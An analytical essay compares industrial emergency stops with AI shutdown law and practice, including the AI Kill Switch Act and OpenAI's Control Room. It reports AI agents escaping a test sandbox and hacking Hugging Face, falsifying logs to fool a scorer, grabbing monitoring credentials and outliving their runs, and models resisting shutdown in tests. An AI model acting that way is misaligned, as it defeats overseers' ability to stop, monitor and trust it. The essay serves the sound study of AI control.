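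Drills help most when something goes wrong in them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to use an automatic aid for diagnosing faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more carefully, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis. A drill in which every alarm is correct and every telephone works would probably teach people to trust the equipment too much. A useful drill for the crews on the platforms neighbouring Piper would have simulated losing contact with both Piper and the shore.

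There is little direct evidence that a written promise to protect people who stop work makes them stop more often, though such protection is plainly fair. Managers' tolerance of tampering seems to matter more. Where managers tolerated it, respondents to DGUV's survey estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33 percent of machines, compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere, and 36.8 percent reported an accident from tampering, compared with 17.9 percent. These are correlations, and firms with badly designed machines may have both more tampering and more tolerant managers.

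A manager can also make stopping less disruptive. On Toyota's assembly lines, pulling the cord first summons a team leader, and the line halts only if the worker and team leader can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation. The worker can therefore raise a doubt without being sure it justifies stopping the line. This delay is suitable for a defect such as a loose bolt, but if a colleague is caught in a conveyor, the belt has to stop at the first pull.

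## What have AI laws and AI companies taken from these rules?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under paragraph 4(e), the people who oversee a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.

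The clause kept the button and the safe state. It left out most of what makes an emergency stop on a machine dependable.

| | Emergency stop on a machine | Article 14(4)(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Usually anyone within reach | The people assigned to oversee the system |
| How fast it works | As quickly as possible without adding risks | Not specified |
| Whether the stop latches | Yes, until someone resets it | Not specified |
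| Whether it works in every operating mode | Yes | Not specified |
| How reliable and independent it is | ISO standards set a minimum | Not specified |

Neither clause requires anyone to press the stop button regularly to check that it works. The AI Act requires providers to test the whole system before selling it, but those tests might not include the button.

Some of the vagueness is hard to avoid, because the Act's high-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, where there are no moving parts to stop. When a company halts software that ranks job applicants, the safe state is probably a person reading the applications. Halting the software doesn't reverse its earlier rejections, so rejected applicants benefit more from another part of Article 14, which lets the overseer disregard or reverse an output.

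The missing latch matters more when an AI system acts by itself. If one employee halts an agent that is sending wrong payments, the clause does not prevent a colleague in another office from restarting it a minute later. Article 14 also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that its product needs no stop button.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The machinery regulation will introduce a version of them for machinery. Technical standards could supply the missing details before these dates, as they did for machines.

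### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. California's legislature had passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

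The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, measured at U.S. cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with a very powerful model but few customers would therefore fall outside the bill. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

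A covered company would have to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill lists inference and access separately, which makes sense because blocking every customer wouldn't stop the company's own staff from running the model. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

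The Secretary could order a company to act after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of these would count if it happened outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
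- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Loss of control is a very broad ground for an order because it requires no harm. For example, an agent that ignores its instructions and books a cheaper flight has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

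The Secretary also can act only after an incident, whereas a safety trip in a chemical plant shuts the process down before the vessel bursts. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This would allow an earlier stop, but an official would have to justify it with a prediction.

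A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it. Japan's rules on driverless vehicles, by contrast, limit a local police chief's provisional suspension to 30 days.

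Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so if an order halted most of its business, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably deter such a company more than the fine.

The bill had at least 11 cosponsors by 5 October, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to introduce it again.

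### Who stops the system first?

Under the reactor and trading rules, the operator is the first to stop the system, and an outside body has a separate power of its own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls a reactor's restart, and an exchange can cancel a firm's orders if the firm can't.

The AI Kill Switch Act details the outside body's power but does not require the company to stop its system on its own initiative. A company would have to maintain the ability to stop the system, report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, and obey any order. Most companies would presumably stop a system that was causing serious damage, if only to limit their liability, but reactor owners have the same incentive and the law does not leave the decision to shut down to them.

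The government could hardly issue its order in the first minutes of an emergency, because the department would first have to learn of the incident, establish what had happened and consult two other officials. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself took about nine days to connect the break-in to its own agents. The order seems more useful against a company that refuses to stop or wants to restart too soon.

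The department would not have its own switch either. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check this by audit or inspection. California's regulator similarly relies on robotaxi companies when it suspends a permit.

The bill probably would not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test does not rule out coverage, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The unreleased model is a bigger obstacle, because the bill applies to technology that a company offers to others. Legislators could fix this by covering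 models that companies use only internally.

### The arguments over a mandatory switch

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter of the bill argues that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down when something goes wrong. Another expects developers who can stop their agents to release products faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. If that incentive were strong enough, no law would be needed. The first argument is more convincing, because customers rarely see whether a supplier has a working stop. Knight Capital, for example, traded for years without a procedure for disconnecting a faulty system.

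Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to use the power quickly enough against a cyberattack, and "far more likely" to use it wrongly. For example, an administration might threaten a company that had criticised it. The bill requires the Secretary to make a finding, consult other officials, report to Congress and face review in court. These requirements do limit the power, but the Secretary also decides the first appeal, and the loss-of-control ground is broad enough to cover many minor faults. A narrower definition of loss of control and an automatic expiry date would help more than another consultation requirement.

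Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and then stop improving. Some probably would, but without a minimum, a company can do even less. The bill also requires the department to renew its rules every year.

A criminal or a foreign government could also take control of the switch and cut off every customer at once, or disable it before an attack, as the Triton malware was meant to do to a plant's safety controllers. The bill slightly reduces the first risk by having the department send orders to the company, whose staff can check that they are genuine, instead of giving the department a remote connection. Companies also need ways to turn off their own servers whether or not a law requires it. But the bill doesn't require a company to keep the switch separate from the systems it controls, and its shutdown standards would be voluntary.

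Stopping a widely used model could also harm people who depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised this concern for businesses. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure and transfers to a backup or an earlier version when writing the rules. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault, as Knight discovered when it went back to old code. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages would also need a way to work without it, and the bill doesn't require customers to prepare one.

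### What OpenAI has built since July

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, it relies on software that monitors models' actions and written reasoning, and on staff who respond to the alerts.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a procedure in which the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light, with the most severe alerts paging them at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule because doubt is enough reason to stop, and staff don't have to prove danger. But it is slow. If both periods run in full, the agents can continue for an hour, while European trading rules require alerts within five seconds.

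On 20 September, an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed to stop a training run after the model found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, someone should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

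OpenAI has since described a system called Control Room, which covers all the models running in its research infrastructure. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains how it works:

1. A researcher registers a new job, and Control Room gives it an identifier. If the model will act as an agent, the job also needs an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that job.
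3. When a researcher or the monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room withdraws the authorisation.
4. The software refuses further requests from that job, and the model produces no more output for it.

OpenAI's *Control Room* promises that this takes no more than 35 seconds from the decision to stop. The delay arises because the system briefly stores recent authorisations instead of checking every request. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the problem, which was up to 15 minutes in September.

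If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests until it recovers, a fail-safe design like that of the railway signals. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

OpenAI's measures correspond to several of the older devices:

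| Measure | What sets it off | Older equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff end an experiment | A person's judgement | Emergency stop |
| The monitor orders Control Room to stop a job | Behaviour that the monitor detects | Trip |
| Jobs stop when Control Room fails | Loss of authorisation | Dead-man device |
| Evaluations end when nobody answers a page (in development in August) | No response from staff | Dead-man device |

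A pressure trip compares a number with a limit, but OpenAI's monitor is an AI model that interprets what another model is doing. It could misread unusual behaviour, and if the two models had similar training, they might share blind spots, which would be a common-cause failure. If Control Room breaks down, a stop follows, but an intruder could prevent the stop by making Control Room keep approving a job. This is a realistic concern because, in July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

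Control Room also leaves the rest of the job running. The model can no longer choose its next step, but a program it has already started on another computer could continue. A trading firm has a similar problem when it cancels its orders but still owns the shares it bought.

There is little outside evidence on these stops. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. That was before the company built its new controls. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often the system has stopped a job or how many stops were false alarms. An outside tester could stage an incident for the monitor to detect, without warning the staff,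 and time how long the model kept producing output. Stopping a job by hand would be an easier test, but it would skip the automatic step that failed in September.

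## Which parts of these rules work for AI systems, and which do not?

The older stop rules rely on somebody controlling the machine and knowing what state it should be in once stopped. Whether this holds for an AI system depends mainly on who runs the model and what it can access.

Most of the older conditions hold in the simplest case, where a developer runs the model in its own data centres and the model only answers requests. An agent is harder to stop because it uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to act on other people's systems. In the hardest case, other people have the model's weights, and none of the older conditions hold. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model.

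### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But agents got out through a piece of shared software, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

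*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would score their work. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

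Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software. The staff took the software offline, rebuilt it and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

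Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI found the link to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. By then, it had begun to halt activity because of a separate alert about its own systems.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
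|---|---|
| 19 July | The ExploitGym runs then in progress |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs, and most of the test environment's network access |
| By 23 July | All known work using the family of research models behind most of the attack |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | One more version from the same family, which staff had missed |

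None of these stops ended the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day.

### What ten minutes costs

Suppose 500 agents each make 12 tool calls a minute, where a tool call is one action such as opening a file or sending a request. Together they make 6,000 calls a minute. If a person intervenes after ten minutes, the agents will have made 60,000 calls, compared with at most 500 if an automatic trip stops them within five seconds.

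| What stops the agents | Time | Actions at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic trip | 5 seconds | 500 |
| OpenAI's Control Room, after the decision to stop | up to 35 seconds | 3,500 |
| A person | 10 minutes | 60,000 |
| OpenAI's alert and review periods, if both run in full | 1 hour | 360,000 |
| The response on 19 July, from the alert to the first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes | about 2 million |

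The rate is hypothetical but plausible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents performed tens of thousands of actions over one weekend. Most such actions are harmless, but a single one can do a lot of harm, so even a five-second trip can't guarantee safety, though it leaves far less to investigate and undo than a slower one would.

### How the older conditions fare

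The table gives a verdict for the two cases in which the developer still runs the model.

| Condition behind the older rules | Model that only answers requests | Agent acting on other people's systems |
|---|---|---|
| A known safe state | Carries over with changes | Carries over with changes |
| A bounded place | Carries over | Carries over with changes |
| A measurable danger signal | Carries over with changes | Carries over with changes |
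| A stop channel the system can't reach | Carries over | Carries over with changes |
| A system indifferent to being stopped | Carries over with changes | Fails |
| Testable failure rates | Carries over with changes | Fails, except for the stop equipment |
| A bearable cost of false stops | Carries over with changes | Carries over with changes |
| A controlled restart | Carries over | Carries over with changes |

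### A safe state in a bounded place

A model that only answers requests is safe once it stops producing output. Customers who depend on its answers need another way to work while it is stopped.

An agent may stop halfway through a job, such as moving a company's files to a new server, and leave half the files in each place. Database software can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but nobody can take back emails already sent. Whoever connects an agent to a tool therefore has to decide beforehand where the agent can safely stop, much as the designer of a driverless shuttle has to choose places to pull over.

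What an agent has made also remains after the agent is stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the shared software. Responders had to deal with these leftovers separately after the stop, as operators do with a reactor's decay heat. They removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

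A data centre has a clear boundary if the developer knows what is running in it. OpenAI missed one version until 29 July, which suggests that this takes a better inventory than the company had. An agent's boundary depends on what it can reach, which in July was much more than OpenAI intended. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes building an "offline world" for training and testing. That restores the boundary for research, but an agent that books flights for a customer can't work offline. Its owner can still limit it to one airline account and a small budget.

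### What would the sensor measure?

Some signs of trouble in an agent, such as attempts to reach a blocked address or the amount of money spent, are as easy to measure as the pressure in a vessel. The alert on 27 June came from one such sign, unusual scanning of the internal network, but people decided to carry on. There is a good case for stopping an agent automatically, without waiting for human approval, when it crosses a limit that no legitimate job should cross.

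Other signs need interpretation. For example, an agent that copies a file may be doing its job or stealing the file. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages. Simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that are more thorough but need more computing power. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models.

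Judging one action at a time can also miss a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI therefore redesigned its safeguards for long-running agents so that the safeguards follow the direction of a whole session and pause it if the model seems to be working around a restriction.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the company made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

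Unlike a gauge in a chemical plant, an AI agent can also alter the records of its own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained such falsified records. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people. But the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and that model had also powered some of the attacking agents. They could not rule out that it had misled them, which would be a common-cause failure in the investigation.

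### Keeping the stop out of reach

An agent may be able to interfere with the switch that turns it off, while a model that can only return text has no direct way to do so. On 19 July, between the alert and the first stop, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Such credentials could help an intruder switch the tool off, much as the Triton attackers targeted a plant's safety controllers.

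The principle of separating protection from control therefore carries over, but designers have to assume that an AI system will look for ways around the separation. Keeping two cables apart helps protect them from the same fire, but it does little against an agent that holds the passwords to both systems. OpenAI similarly advises organisations to expect models to attack the control systems themselves.

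Outside reviewers have found similar gaps. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

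### Does the system resist being stopped?

A conveyor belt does not interfere with its own stop cord, but some AI models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, Palisade Research, 2025) found that several leading models sometimes did this to finish a simple task, some even when instructed not to. In the worst combination of model and prompt wording, the model interfered in 97 percent of runs.

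Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told to complete the tasks and to allow the shutdown, but the instructions didn't make clear which took priority. When the researchers stated that the shutdown did, the models they tested complied. Palisade later tried its own clearer instructions and reported that interference became rarer but persisted in some models.

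Unclear instructions probably explain much of the behaviour. That is only partly reassuring, because a stop button that works only when the operator has phrased the job carefully would fail any machinery standard. If the cause were instead a habit of finishing the task no matter what, developers would have to train it out, which is harder than rewording instructions. Clearer wording may also become less effective during long sessions, because OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less reliably in them, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

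Stopping one of the July agents did little to stop the group, even though the agents did not try to protect their own runs. These experiments did not cover that problem. Some of the July agents volunteered for trials that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. Some also set up programs that sent information to the message board after their own run had ended. A stop rule for agents therefore has to cover everything working on the same project.

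In theory, a system could also be designed to accept being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) models a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose the robot considers an action equally likely to be worth 10 or minus 20 to the owner. Acting is worth minus 5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and lets the owner decide, the owner allows it only when it is good, so the average is 5. The robot therefore does best by letting the owner switch it off.

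But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, it gains nothing by letting the owner decide. If it also thinks the owner stops good actions one time in ten, deferring is worth only 9, so it does better by preventing the stop. Nobody has shown how to give a large model the right kind of doubt about the value of its actions and preserve that doubt through training.

### Counting failures

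Engineers can test the stop equipment around an AI system much as they test a shutdown valve. If they send a stop command to 1,000 jobs and three keep running, the measured failure rate is 0.3%, and they can repeat the test every month.

It is harder to put a failure rate on the model's own behaviour. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents involving software, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that software causes accidents when what its design makes it do is wrong for the situation, not by wearing out and failing at random as a valve does. A failure rate measured in one situation may therefore mean little in another.

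OpenAI's tests fit this argument. The company used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests without the usual safeguards, while Astra, a newer model, never did. In a related evaluation, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used the software and instructions that its customers get. The rate therefore depends on the setting as well as the model, so a new setting needs new tests.

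A model can pass every test and still misbehave later. If it misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, it has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 tests in a set. At that rate, about 12 of 1,200 agents would misbehave, and it took only one agent to start the main message board in July.

The failures weren't independent either. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, some of which are probably impossible. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active there when the attack began soon joined it. Multiplying the failure rates of separate agents would have made a joint failure seem far less likely than it was, as it did for Salem's two breakers.

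### What false stops cost

The 500 agents in the earlier example make 8.64 million tool calls a day. A monitor that wrongly stops one call in a million would cause about nine false stops a day, and one that wrongly stops one in 100,000 would cause about 86. Either rate may be tolerable if each stop pauses one agent for a few minutes, but not if each stop halts all 500.

OpenAI warns customers that its monitors may stop legitimate work by mistake. It may ask users of ChatGPT or its coding tool to review the action before continuing, while a task sent through another company's software stops outright. The review makes a mistaken stop much less disruptive, but users may approve the action without checking it, much as Citigroup's trader clicked through 711 warnings at once. For the few actions that could do serious harm, a block that the user can't override is safer.

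A stop for the whole company costs far more. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in strengthening its safeguards, and experts estimated that the computing power used to investigate the hack alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Competitors may not stop at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, believed following its own safeguards would make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. The owner of a chemical plant also loses sales to rivals during a shutdown, but doesn't usually fear, as an AI company might, that a week's delay will decide who leads the industry.

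### Who checks before the restart?

OpenAI's restart on 7 July is an example of what to avoid. The company fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing within two days, before the leaders of its incident response understood how far the agents were working together.

It was more careful after the attack. It paused its most capable models in research wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped training the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

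The second pause followed the escape on 20 September and lasted 11 days. Before lifting it on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the rebuilt environment. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from their isolated environments to the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used. This was a proof test, because it exercised the whole barrier and found hidden faults. OpenAI also said it had improved its shutdown systems.

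But OpenAI decided by itself when each pause should end. The operator of a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit needs permission to restart it from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no commercial interest in the restart. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. OpenAI had set the scope of the METR inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report. An outside body with that kind of access could also check the repairs before a restart. Developers could adopt this check more easily than any other part of the older rules.

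### When other people hold the weights

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed publishing a model's weights. It wanted more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back after release, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. It released the model the following month.

After a model is released, each holder of a copy has a separate machine with a separate switch. A company that runs a copy in its own data centre can monitor it, stop it and control its restart. But the developer doesn't know where all the copies are, receives no danger signal from them and can't send a stop command that every holder must obey. A built-in shutdown function wouldn't help much, because a holder who found it inconvenient could remove it, just as German machine operators defeated their interlocks in about 12 minutes. Failure rates measured before release may no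 longer apply after a holder retrains the model.

All eight conditions therefore fail for the developer and for a regulator that wants to stop every copy. Cloud companies could still shut down the copies they host, which might include those run by many of the largest users. Any other protection has to come before release, through testing and security against theft.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has considered what governments could do if an uncontrolled AI had already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer examined three drastic options:

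- Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. They would also damage power grids and much else that people need to survive, and some of the computers might keep working.
- Governments could try to shut down the internet. It has no central switch, and its designers meant it to keep working when parts of it fail, so a shutdown would need the cooperation of a great many operators.
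- Specialised AI programs could compete with the rogue system for computers or hunt it down. Those programs might become a new problem themselves.

Vermeer concluded that the existing options might well be inadequate, and that governments would need to plan and coordinate long before such an emergency. The scenario is much more extreme than the events of July, when the models were running on OpenAI's own computers. Still, his three options give an idea of what would have to be sacrificed to stop a machine when nobody knows where it is.

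### Are the comparisons misleading?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people can keep control of AI with methods like those used in other fields, including fail-safes, circuit breakers and giving a program only the access it needs. The July incident partly supports this view. Shared credentials, a connection that should have been closed and an alert that nobody acted on are ordinary engineering failures that can be fixed with existing methods.

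In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argue that AI combines the worst difficulties of nuclear reactors, space probes and computer security. A reactor can go out of control faster than its operators can react, but physicists understood the chain reaction far better than anyone understands the inside of a large model. On this view, copying a reactor's emergency stop for AI without a comparable understanding of the system creates false confidence.

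The older rules also grew out of accidents. Salem led to better breakers and the flash crash led to price bands, but people survived both and could make changes. An investigator on the METR inquiry, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Nobody can know yet whether it is, but a more capable group of agents might hide better, and OpenAI needed nine days and another company's disclosure to recognise this attack.
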